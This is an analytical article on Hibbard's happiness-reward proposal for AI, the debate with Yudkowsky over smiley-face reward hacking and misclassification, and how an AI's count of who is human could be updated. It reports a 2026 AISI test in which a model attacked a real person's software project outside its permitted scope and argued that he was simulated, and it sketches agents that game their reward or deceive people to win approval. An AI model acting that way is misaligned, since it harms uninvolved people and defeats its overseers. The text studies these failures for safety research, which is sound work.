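# Human welfare as the goal of a reward-maximising agent, including the welfare of the dead

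## The proposal to reward machines for human happiness

One proposal for making very capable artificial intelligence (AI) safe is to give it the goal of making people happy. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed the idea in papers, books and mailing-list messages between 2001 and 2014. He expected that machines would one day know billions of people personally, and he doubted that any code of laws could restrain them. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) pictured a super-intelligent lawyer searching the code for loopholes. He wanted to shape the machine's goals instead. Whoever builds such a machine has to decide how it recognises people and tells whether they are happy, how it combines the happiness of many people into one quantity, and what value it gives to someone who has died. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the nonprofit Singularity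 Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), thought the approach would end in disaster, and he and Hibbard argued about it publicly from 2003 onwards.

### Reward, return and utility

Hibbard framed his proposal in terms of reinforcement learning (RL). An RL agent learns to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time, where the reward is a number it receives at each time step. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2015), *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard gave the example of DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games. The program starts with no knowledge of a game except that a high score is the goal. From experience it learns a function that estimates the score it can expect from each possible move, given the current screen.

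An action can pay off now and cost a great deal later, so the agent needs a way to compare whole streams of reward. The usual quantity is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counted for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose an agent's reward is one person's happiness, and it can either give her a drug or help her find work she likes. Over four steps, the drug yields rewards of 10, −4, −4 and −4, and the work yields 1, 3, 3 and 3. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the drug has a return of 10 − 3.6 − 3.24 − 2.916 = 0.244 and the work has a return of 1 + 2.7 + 2.43 + 2.187 = 8.317, so the agent helps her find work. With γ = 0.5, the returns are 6.5 for the drug and 3.625 for the work, so the agent gives her the drug. The choice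 changes at a γ of about 0.63, even though her reactions to the drug and the work stay the same.

A utility function is a more general rule that gives a number to each possible history of the world, or to the agent's model of it. Hibbard told Muehlhauser that a utility function can express any set of preferences that is complete (the agent can rank any two outcomes) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). So someone who knows only that an agent maximises utility knows very little about what it pursues.

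The difference between reward and utility matters for reading Hibbard's early work. In standard usage, an agent receives reward from its environment but calculates utility itself. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard said he had informally used "reinforcement learning" for any agent that maximises a discounted sum of future utilities. His papers of 2001 to 2006 are therefore best read as proposals about what the reward or utility should measure. They leave fairly open whether it comes from the environment or is calculated by the agent.

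### Happiness and welfare

Hibbard usually wrote "happiness", but the proposal is of interest because it bears on welfare, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers have three main theories of welfare. According to hedonism, welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, so two lives that feel exactly alike are equally good. On desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, and in some versions this holds even if she never finds out that she got it. On objective-list theories, certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, improve a life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them.

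In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) rejected designing a complicated formula for well-being, arguing that people keep more freedom if each of them expresses their own well-being through their happiness. He specified that the machine should look for expressions of long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure.

Robin Lee Powell challenged Hibbard on this in June 2006 on SL4, a mailing list for discussing superintelligent machines and other far-reaching technology. Powell objected that a machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on, and that this would be long-term satisfaction. Hibbard replied that most people would not recognise it as satisfaction, which they see in someone who is physically and socially active, has love and meaningful work, and enjoys curious conversation. Powell answered that he cared about what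 people say they want, whereas the machine would pursue only what makes them happy. Hibbard responded that what people say is a large part of how they express their emotions.

All three theories of welfare appear in this exchange. Powell's point about pleasure centres is a problem for the proposal if welfare is pleasure, and his second point appeals to people's desires. Hibbard's catalogue of love, work and conversation looks like an objective list, but he based it on what people generally recognise as a satisfied life and did not argue that these things are good in themselves.

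### How the proposal changed between 2001 and 2005

In the first version of Hibbard's proposal, relatively simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire this learned recognition into far more intelligent machines as the fixed source of positive and negative reinforcement. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness and measures of quality of life such as health and wealth, and would treat these predictions as values too.

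He called these built-in values "emotions", and the main one love. He wanted no reward for the machine's own interests, because people could not follow how such a mind resolved a conflict between its interests and theirs. He did think people would be responsible for the machines' happiness, which is a separate subject. Daswani and Leike (2015), for instance, proposed formally defining an RL agent's happiness as the difference between the value of what it obtains and the value it expected.

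The 2001 article already warned against combining people's happiness into a single number. A machine that maximised average happiness, for example, might be rewarded when unhappy people died. Hibbard's alternative was modelled on a mother's love for her children, since she values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. *Emotions Versus Laws* (2002) kept both the hard-wired recognition and the comparison with a mother, but neither article expressed that comparison as a formula.

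In a message to SL4 on 26 May, Hibbard (2003) defended rewarding an AI for human happiness, as detected in faces and voices, against the suggestion that it should have universal altruism instead. He argued that such altruism can only be defined in words, which a machine must learn to connect to sensory experience before they mean anything to it. But reinforcement learning needs a reward from the start, so the first reward has to be something the machine can detect before it understands language. A programmer could build a detector for smiles and tones of voice with the technology of the time or soon after. Hibbard also argued that a goal broader than human welfare might one day work against humans. Yudkowsky replied within days that drugs or tiny mannequins would satisfy the proposed detector. In a message of 30 May, Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent mind would learn to associate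 happiness with things like family life, freedom and friends, much as a baby's simple responses to warmth and milk grow into a rich attachment to its mother.

Hibbard made the largest revision in 2004, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*. He gave up fixed recognition because the world changes, and intelligent machines would make it change faster. He proposed two sets of learning processes instead. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the humans it currently recognises agree with it, so those humans influence whom it recognises later. The other set learns how to act in the world, and is rewarded for human happiness as the first set currently identifies it.

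The same paper adds three provisions. The machine should weight long-term happiness heavily, to avoid choices like the one in the drug example above. It should probably weight unhappiness much more than happiness. It may also keep counting people after they die, at the most unhappy value possible, so that it gains nothing from the death of someone miserable.

A year later Hibbard repeated the rule for the dead and added a stronger rule for balancing the happiness of the living. He took it from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would want to distribute wealth to make the worst off as well off as possible. Hibbard applied this idea to happiness and proposed that machines should try to maximise the happiness of the least happy people. He thought the principle suited an unpredictable future and would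 protect a minority whom the majority wanted to oppress. He also saw that a few people whom nothing could console might absorb all of the machines' effort, and he could only hope that a superintelligence would find no one beyond help. In both papers he held that the final choice of values was a matter for politics.

### The six conditions of June 2006

In June 2006 Yudkowsky asked for comments on a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). In the draft he quoted the 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. In a message of 5 June, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation and criticising an idea that the 2004 paper had replaced. Yudkowsky (2006) replied on 6 June that he saw no relevant difference between the two versions.

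The following day Hibbard (2006), in a message of 7 June, set out the scenario that he thought a critic should have to defeat. In it, a superintelligence has these features:

1. It recognises humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and it keeps relearning this as humans evolve, even if they become superintelligences themselves.
2. It values people after death at the maximally unhappy value, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people.
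3. It combines the happiness of many people in some way, such as averaging, that gives it no motive simply to increase or decrease their number.
4. It weights unhappiness more strongly than happiness, so that it concentrates on helping unhappy people.
5. It develops models of all humans and of what produces long-term happiness in each of them.
6. It develops models of how humans interact and of how these interactions affect each person's happiness.

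Conditions 2, 3 and 4 determine how the reward depends on people's happiness, and the other three concern what the machine knows. Most of the list restates the earlier papers, with two changes. Averaging, which Hibbard had warned against in 2001, is now acceptable, presumably because condition 2 stops a death from raising the average. Condition 4 returns to the milder wording of 2004, without the Rawlsian priority for the least happy.

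The list was meant to separate two charges that Hibbard thought Yudkowsky had conflated. The first is that RL cannot produce real intelligence. The second is that it can, but the resulting machine will lack friendliness, the early alignment literature's word for an AI's reliably acting in ways that are good for people. Hibbard held that the smiley-face example supported neither charge, because its machine was intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but could not tell a drawing from a person. He wrote that the ideal criticism would show in general that RL must fail. A critic who could offer only an example should choose a strong scenario, because a failure in a weaker one shows only that the criticism depends on that weakness.

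The list is in effect a thought experiment about whether a machine with this goal would still do something terrible if its engineers had succeeded in several hard tasks. Hibbard did not say how to meet the conditions, and he acknowledged that reinforcement learning would first require solving a number of open problems.

Yudkowsky (2006), in his reply of 12 June, said that conditions 2 to 6 had no bearing on his criticism and compared them to "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". His objection concerned an earlier step, which is how a machine comes to sort the world into humans and non-humans, happy and unhappy, in the way its designers intend. A more powerful machine trained on the same examples could still sort new cases differently. If it does, a rule about averaging or about the dead applies to the wrong things, however well drafted the rule is. Condition 1 does address sorting, but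 Yudkowsky thought it assumed what was in dispute. He also preferred the wording "classify in the same way humans do" to "recognise as accurately as any human", because the second phrase suggests that the right answer is in the data.

In his last reply, of 15 June, Hibbard (2006) accepted the new wording and offered "within the gamut of general human consensus" as an alternative, but he did not accept that the change made a difference. He argued that people agree almost unanimously about what is human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to agree with them. He also thought no one could prove that an AI would stay friendly for ever, so a designer could at most make it more likely. He did not respond to the remark about deck chairs.

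Hibbard's later work moved away from happiness as a reward. By his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he was writing about utility functions that a machine would derive from what it learned of human values, and he regarded rewards sent from the environment as a poor model of real agents. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gave mathematical definitions for such a design. The 2006 disagreement came up again in the dialogue. Hibbard maintained that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn what humans value. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, answered that the ability to learn human values does not give a machine a motive to serve them. Hibbard attributed the difference to intuition and said that if he had a proof of a solution, he would publish it.

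## Learning to classify people and happiness

Yudkowsky meant his smiley-face scenario as a likely result of ordinary machine learning followed by a large increase in power, but Hibbard read it as a story about a stupid machine. In Hibbard's 2001 design, a recogniser trained on examples supplies the reward of a much more capable agent. Yudkowsky worried about how the recogniser would classify cases that its trainers never thought of.

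### From smiles to smiley faces

Suppose the trainers show the recogniser many smiling people, labelled positive, and many other things, labelled negative. The recogniser learns a rule that fits the labels. The rule may be close to "a happy human being" or closer to "a curved mouth under two eyes". Both rules give the same answers on the training examples, so the trainers cannot tell which one the recogniser has learned.

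The designers then build the rule into the agent as its source of reward, after which the agent has no separate record of what they meant. In his message of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky warned against imagining an AI that reads through its code and returns it to the programmers when it finds a mistake. The AI consists entirely of its code, so it has no separate part that could object to the mistake.

While the agent is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well. The trainers never label a microscopic smiley face as negative, because nobody has made one. Once the agent can rearrange matter on a large scale, it can make them, and if its rule counts them as smiles, they are the easiest smiles to produce. The trainers will frown, but Yudkowsky argued that by then the reward from a vast number of smiley faces outweighs the penalty.

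Molecular smiley faces need so little matter that an agent could favour making them even if its rule is very unlikely to count them as smiles. In an invented example, each face weighs a billionth of a gram, so the matter in one 60-kilogram person would make 60 trillion of them. An agent that maximises the expected number of smiles, and gives only a one-in-a-trillion chance that its rule counts these faces, still expects 60 smiles from that matter, compared with one from the person. Hibbard's later suggestion of averaging people's happiness does not remove the problem. If 8 billion people have an average happiness of 6 out of 10, and the recogniser also counts 8 trillion smiley faces as people with a happiness of 10, the average rises to 9.996.

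In this scenario the agent faithfully pursues a wrong reward. Even a perfect recogniser would leave another risk, which researchers now call goal misgeneralisation. This happens when a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues something that was only correlated with the intended goal during training. For example, if happy people always thanked the agent while it was learning, it might come to seek thanks. Its trainers would see no difference until it found a way to get thanks from unhappy people.

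### Telling things apart and classifying them

Hibbard immediately replied that any superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and so could not mistake a molecular smiley face for a person. Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that this confuses two abilities, telling things apart and classifying them. A machine can tell two images apart by comparing their pixels, and it needs no information beyond the images. To classify them as positive or negative, it needs a rule that the images don't contain.

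He illustrated this with two small sets of data. The AI trains on the first, which contains three human smiles as positive examples and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars as negative ones. Then it becomes superintelligent and meets the second, which contains eighteen new items, including galaxies, nanofactories (machines that build things molecule by molecule) and three tiny smiley faces. At least two rules fit everything it has learned:

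| Items | "A smiling human" | "Anything shaped like a smile" |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 human smiles | positive | positive |
| Training: 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars | negative | negative |
| New: 2 human smiles | positive | positive |
| New: 3 molecular smiley faces | negative | **positive** |
| New: 13 dogs, cats, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | negative | negative |

An AI using the right-hand rule can distinguish the smiley faces from people and list the physical differences between them and a human smile. It still classifies both as positive, as a person might classify both a violin and a drum as instruments. More intelligence would let it list more differences, but would give it no reason to classify the smiley faces differently.

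The number of possible rules is very large. Eighteen items can be sorted into two groups in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways, all of them compatible with the fifteen training labels. For black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2 to the power of that number of ways to sort them. Each labelled example only halves the number of sortings that remain. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others, determines which of the rest it picks. Yudkowsky concluded that designers must give the AI extra information before it meets the new cases, and that it is risky for them not to understand how it sorted the old ones.

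This calculation shows that the labels do not settle the answer, but it does not show which answer a real learner will give. By the same calculation, a learner trained on the first set might call the next dog a smile. Learners rarely do anything like that in practice, because their biases favour simple rules that fit the regularities of the world. The argument therefore shows that the smiley-face outcome is possible. How likely it is remains an empirical question, which depends on whether a machine's biases resemble ours in cases far from its training.

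### The story of the tanks

Yudkowsky supported the argument in his draft chapter with a story about the US Army. In the version he later told at length, researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly sorts another 100 photographs that the researchers had kept back. But when the Pentagon tries it on its own pictures, it does no better than chance. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

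In the 2006 exchange, both men described this as an experiment the Army had carried out. But two years later, Yudkowsky said that he had come across several versions of the story, some presented as fact, and had never found an original source. The story is best read as a parable and is not evidence of how often learners go wrong.

The tank story shows why a test can mislead. The 100 photographs kept back for testing came from the same photographers on the same days, so a weather detector would pass as easily as a tank detector. Whether the network looks stupid also depends on what its designers wanted. Yudkowsky noted that if the Army had wanted a weather detector and got a tank detector from the same pictures, people would have called the network stupid for missing the weather.

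### Hibbard's replies

In his message of 15 June, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an algorithm that Hibbard had never proposed. He wrote that reinforcement learning is the statement of a problem, which many algorithms may solve, including some not yet discovered. He counted natural selection as reinforcement learning, since survival reinforces mutations, and also science, since successful predictions reinforce theories. He therefore argued that the failure of one primitive neural network proves little, and that the human brain, which he took to be a reinforcement learner, shows that some algorithm is good enough.

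The example of the brain shows only that humans learn to classify as other humans do, and they have similar bodies, a shared evolutionary history and years of upbringing by other people. A machine could become equally capable by another route and have different biases.

Hibbard's main objection was still that a machine able to rule the world would not fail at a distinction any human finds trivial. He remarked that inconsistent assumptions can be used to demonstrate anything. The objection has intuitive force, because a machine that rules the world must classify weapons, lies and human intentions correctly, and it would be odd if it could not do the same for smiles.

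An agent that can tell smiles from molecular smiley faces might still classify both as smiles. When an agent misjudges an army or a lie, it makes false predictions and can learn from them. But if it counts a molecular smiley face as a smile, it correctly predicts that its reward will go up, so it has no error to learn from. Yudkowsky also argued in 2008 that if the superintelligence does see that smiles and happiness are different, that counts against the original proposal, because the agent's reward is still for smiles.

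He replied that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would come to classify things as they do, which is harder to dismiss. He argued that people constantly rely on shared classifications to know what others mean. He allowed that there would be ambiguous cases and minor disagreements, so no AI could match everyone. But the machine would find a consensus where one exists, and there is a very clear consensus that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

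### Counterfeit agreement

Hibbard's 2004 design already used agreement with people as the reward for recognition. Yudkowsky replied that this moves the problem without solving it, since the machine must also classify what counts as agreement. It might fill space with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead of tiny smiley faces. A person sees at once that this is not agreement, but the machine needs a rule to reach the same conclusion, and it must learn that rule from examples too.

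The design is also circular, because anyone the machine recognises as human helps to decide whom it recognises next. Suppose 100 people are teaching it, and it comes to count 101 talking devices as people. If it goes by the majority, the devices can outvote the people on what a person is. Hibbard did not discuss the example of the speakers. He would presumably have said that the consensus excludes them as clearly as it excludes smiley faces. That is true of the consensus among people, but the machine may not have learned it.

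Yudkowsky has also used a case that does not depend on bizarre objects. Imagine an AI that considers two hypotheses about its goal: that it should bring about what people value, or that it should bring about what people approve of. Ordinary examples fit both. To find out which is right, it could construct something that looks good to people and is in fact bad for them. People will approve of it, and the AI will conclude that approval was the goal. Here the human labels are themselves mistaken, so a learner that agrees with them perfectly learns the wrong thing. This seems a more serious difficulty for Hibbard than the speakers, because greater skill at matching the consensus makes it worse. (An agent may also change people so that they approve of more, which is a separate problem about measurement.)

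In 2008 Yudkowsky named the general mistake "magical categories". These are simple words, such as "happy" or "good", that a designer expects to specify all the behaviour the machine should have. He thought Hibbard found it obvious that a smiley face is not a smile because Hibbard knew he did not want a machine to make smiley faces. In Yudkowsky's view, the boundaries of such categories depend on our values, and people sometimes work out a boundary only when a new case requires it. Nobody in ancient Greece had to decide whether switching off a ventilator is killing, so examples of living and dead people from that period could not teach a machine the answer. Hibbard's consensus is of little use in such cases, because it does not exist until people have argued about them.

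One remedy is to let the recogniser give a third answer, "unlike anything I was trained on", and refer those cases to people. This would catch many strange objects, but not those that differ from the training examples only in features the recogniser does not represent, just as a colour-blind sorter would miss an apple that is unusual only in its colour.

### What language models changed

For about fifteen years, both sides argued from intuition and small examples. Then developers built large language models, which learn by predicting huge amounts of human text and usually learn afterwards from people's ratings of their answers. These ratings roughly resemble Hibbard's reward for agreement. The models can easily explain that a molecular smiley face is not a happy person.

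Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should change minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's organisation was by then called. His evidence was GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. It generally gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and it usually did what its users meant even when their literal words allowed something else. Barnett thought that people at MIRI had expected two difficulties. The first was specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person does, and the second was making an AI care about that function. He argued that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards removing the first, since anyone could ask it about an outcome and read its answer.

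Barnett argued that judgements about human values were now available in a usable form. A designer could not use an AI's understanding of these values if the AI kept silent or lied about them. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand them. As evidence of what MIRI had once expected, he quoted MIRI researcher Nate Soares, who wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

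Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was getting the right thing into an AI's preferences, and that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. A better predictive model, he said, helps only in the way that smoother ball-bearings would help someone building a perpetual motion machine. Soares added that the difficult task is to find concepts that remain good when a powerful agent pursues them to an extreme, rather than to give sensible answers to ethical questions. He doubted that ordinary people can find such concepts directly either.

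Their answer has a quantitative version. As a model's picture of the world improves, it takes less extra information to point to any given thing in that picture, including human happiness. But the same is true of human approval and of the signal that training rewards. Better understanding therefore need not make the intended goal easier for training to find relative to its rivals, which is what matters.

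Barnett seems to have a fair case about the history, since some of Yudkowsky's early writing does treat the category boundary as the central problem. In 2008 he described the real difficulty of friendly AI as communicating boundaries, such as that of "good", that no set of training data fully marks out. His colleague Rob Bensinger also acknowledged that neither of them had predicted such good command of language so early. But MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, states that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must also somehow be built to pursue them. MIRI therefore did not invent the distinction between understanding goals and pursuing them as an excuse after GPT-4.

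Hibbard was right that a learner trained largely on human judgements would come to share many of them, and his critics gave little reason to expect this to go so well. But he also assumed that a designer could make such judgements the goal of an agent far more capable than its teachers, and a language model that answers questions sensibly does not test that assumption.

### How reliable recognition is now

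Hibbard's first condition, set in 2006, was that the machine recognise humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of elementary abilities, gives some idea of how close current systems are. It tests 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in sets of four close variants, so that the researchers could check whether a model that gets one right also gets the others right.

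The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

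These figures probably overstate everyday errors, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five trial models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, shows that models have similar weaknesses on its 387 tasks. Its researchers combined the results of several models and counted 181 failures in which a model misidentified an object, a person or a person's role. When software let the models work through the tasks in several steps, 147 such failures remained.

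The best systems usually recognise ordinary things about as well as people do, but they sometimes make mistakes that people would not. If these mistakes were random, an agent that watched billions of people might be able to average them out. The danger in Yudkowsky's scenario is an agent that looks for its recogniser's mistakes. Suppose the recogniser is right about 99.99% of a million situations the agent could bring about. That leaves 100 mistakes, and if one of them scores higher than any genuinely happy situation, the agent will choose it, however accurate the recogniser is about the rest. Similarly, a network that generates faces mostly produces normal-looking ones, but a search for the image that a face detector scores highest can produce something no person would call a face.

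### Knowing and acting

The replies to Barnett depend on the claim that an AI can judge correctly and still not act on its judgement. In 2023, critics could fairly ask what evidence would show that a model predicts human values without holding them. An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models' cybersecurity skills when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted.

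In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. They let the model continue from a summary of its earlier work, to which they added information such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the permitted scope, but even with sixteen it kept attacking in every run. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

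Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even when they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the researchers found a clear gap between answers and conduct in three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real. Conduct also varied considerably between models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, and three other models in between 0% and 13%.

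The models' written reasoning suggests that knowing and caring may not be entirely separate. Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated character, for poor reasons. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid justification, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They think this is evidence of motivated reasoning. If they are right, a system that can classify people correctly may misclassify them when the correct answer would interfere with its task.

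That possibility is awkward for Hibbard, who wanted the machine's recognition of people to govern its actions. In his design, recognition determines the reward. He could correctly answer that none of these models had human happiness as its reward, which limits what the experiment can show about his agent. The replays also took place in a simulation, so a model that suspected it was in one was correct. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it suspected this too often. But the original target was a real person, and Mythos 5 also called him a simulated character at the time.

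The researchers suggest that the model's alignment training, meant to make it behave as its developers intend, may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They did not test this, which would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, a designer could not check Hibbard's machine just by asking it who is human and who is happy, because good answers would not show how it treats people during a long task.

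## Deciding who counts as human as people change

A machine that classified everyone correctly today could still make mistakes later, because people may change. Someone might replace parts of her brain with electronics, or become an upload, a computer program that reproduces her brain closely enough to think and behave as she did. She might then run several copies of the program. Hibbard had such changes in mind in 2006 when he required the machine to keep relearning what humans are, even if they became superintelligences.

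A definition fixed in advance has to rely on some feature of people as they are now. If a human is a living body with human DNA, an uploaded mind is not human. Hibbard's machine would presumably treat a woman who uploads her mind as dead and give her the lowest possible value, so it would have a reason to stop her, however much she wanted to upload. If a human is anything that talks and behaves like one, a chatbot may qualify. The designers could instead list everyone alive when they switch the machine on, but the list would leave out every child born afterwards.

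Gradual change is a problem for any sharp boundary between human and non-human. Suppose surgeons replace a man's neurons with artificial ones, 1% at a time. Under a definition that requires a mostly biological brain, he counts as human when 51% of his neurons are biological but not when 49% are, though he may notice no difference.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an upload should count. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively proposed that an accurate enough emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They also suggested that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Others, such as John Searle, deny that running the right program is enough to have a mind. A designer who fixes the definition of "human" today has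 to decide whether to include uploads before any exist.

### Hibbard's rule for updating the population

In the 2015 version of his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard described an agent that learns what each person in the counted population, D, thinks of possible futures. Each member's model gives a future a value between 0 and 1, and the agent's utility is based on the average. Hibbard compared these equal limits to "one person, one vote". His equations do not update D, but he suggested a way to do it:

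D at the next step = everyone whom the members of D at this step judge, by consensus, to be human

The purpose was to include beings that people create by new means and that deserve to have their values represented. Hibbard recognised that letting an agent's goal change is risky, but he thought it riskier to leave the goal fixed while humanity changes. He asked whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today.

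The agent does not count future members when it chooses its next action. To see why, suppose that 100 people give the present state of the world an average value of 0.6, and that the agent could create 900 minds that give every state a 1. If it counted everyone who would exist after the action, creating them would raise the average to 0.96. Hibbard's agent counts only the 100 present members, so it gains nothing from the new minds unless those members want them to exist. (Whether creating happy people is good in itself is a separate question.)

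Moret proposed a similar rule for the same reason in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*. The AI acts on the wishes of all sentient beings that exist now, and later includes any new ones. Moret argued that the beings already included would foresee the effect of creating a huge number of easily satisfied minds, and would not want it. But he was writing about idealised wishes, which the AI would work out by modelling what each being would want with far more knowledge and time to think. Hibbard's members are ordinary people, who might well admit a group without foreseeing the consequences.

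The agent may also influence the decision. Hibbard made the update a fixed part of the design, so the agent cannot refuse it even when it does not serve the agent's current goal. But the agent's ordinary actions still affect what people believe. If the agent foresees that admitting a group would lead to futures that the present members value less, it has a reason to persuade them that the group is not human.

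### How a vote can replace the voters

Hibbard did not say how much agreement makes a consensus. A simple majority is the easiest case to work through. Suppose D has 100 members, and 51 of them vote to admit 60 new beings that always vote as a bloc. D now has 160 members and a majority is 81, so the bloc needs only 21 of the original members to win any vote, including votes on who is human:

| Vote | Members before | Votes in favour | Members after |
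|---|---|---|---|
| Admit 60 newcomers | 100 | 51 original members | 160 |
| Expel 79 original members | 160 | 60 newcomers and 21 original members | 81 |
| Expel the other 21 original members | 81 | 60 newcomers | 60 |

After three votes, none of the original members still counts as human. The second vote removes at least 30 of the 51 who voted to admit the newcomers.

Mass-produced minds would make voting blocs easy to create. Bostrom and Shulman argued that once someone can manufacture minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of such minds.

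A majority can also abuse the rule without any newcomers. If 51 of the 100 members judge the other 49 not to be human, D shrinks to 51. Then 26 of those can expel 25, and so on, until two members remain after seven votes. People who expected to be next would probably stop this long before the end, but a majority that felt secure might well take the first step. Hibbard acknowledged the danger, noting that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery in the United States outlasted the adoption of its constitution by most of a century. His formula gives extra weight to members who are badly off, but this doesn't protect an expelled minority, because they are no longer members.

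Requiring more agreement would make it harder to admit a hostile bloc but easier to expel a minority. Hibbard's rule redefines the whole of D at each step, so people need the consensus to stay in as well as to enter. If consensus means 90%, a newcomer needs 90 of the 100 votes, and any 11 members can remove an existing member by refusing to call her human. If it means unanimity, a single member can do this.

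A better version would leave D unchanged unless a large majority wanted a change in either direction. With a threshold of three-quarters, the 60 newcomers would need 75 votes to enter. Once in, they would need the support of 60 original members to expel anyone, instead of 21. But early mistakes would be hard to correct. If the first 100 members have wrongly left out some group, 26 of them can keep it out for as long as they like.

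Hibbard's earlier appeal to near-unanimous agreement about who is human helps little here, because he proposed the rule for new kinds of being, and people are likely to disagree about them.

### One share or two for a copied person

If each copy of a person gets a full share, copying is a way to gain power. If one member out of 100 makes 99 copies of herself, she and her copies hold 100 of 199 shares, a majority. The alternative is for them to divide one share, which seems reasonable at the moment of copying, when they would all say the same thing. But they will later have different experiences, and if one of them falls ill ten years later, her illness will count for a hundredth as much as her neighbour's.

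Part of the difficulty is that a share in Hibbard's design is something like a vote, but he also uses it provisionally as a measure of well-being. For measuring well-being, it matters how much experience the copies have between them. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asked whether two identical brains in identical states have one experience or two, which he distinguished from whether they are one person or two. In later propositions, Bostrom and Shulman held that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. If so, it is twice as bad for two copies to be in pain as for one, even if they are in some sense the same person, and an agent that gives them a single share undercounts their suffering.

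An intermediate rule would let the copies' shares grow as they diverge. *New in Draft*, a post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, similarly suggests that when a person dies and leaves a duplicate or a backup, the loss may be more like an ordinary death the more the two differ. Independent existence may also matter in itself, for example if two duplicates separated twenty years ago and have lived almost identical lives among different people. A simple version of the rule would give each of two copies a share of (1 + d)/2, where d measures how far they have diverged, from 0 for identical to 1 for as different as strangers. Their combined share would then grow from one to two. Someone would still have to decide how to measure d and whether time apart contributes to it. People could also gain influence by making copies and waiting for them to diverge.

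Another solution is to treat moral status and political power separately. Bostrom and Shulman suggested that a society might limit the political power of copies that someone had mass-produced illegally, even if each copy had the same moral status as anyone else. In Hibbard's design, a copy could then have a full share in the average but less say in who counts as human. This would protect the membership of D, but the copies would still dominate the average and so largely determine what the agent does. Some limit on copying itself therefore seems hard to avoid.

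### When the agent's model no longer contains humans

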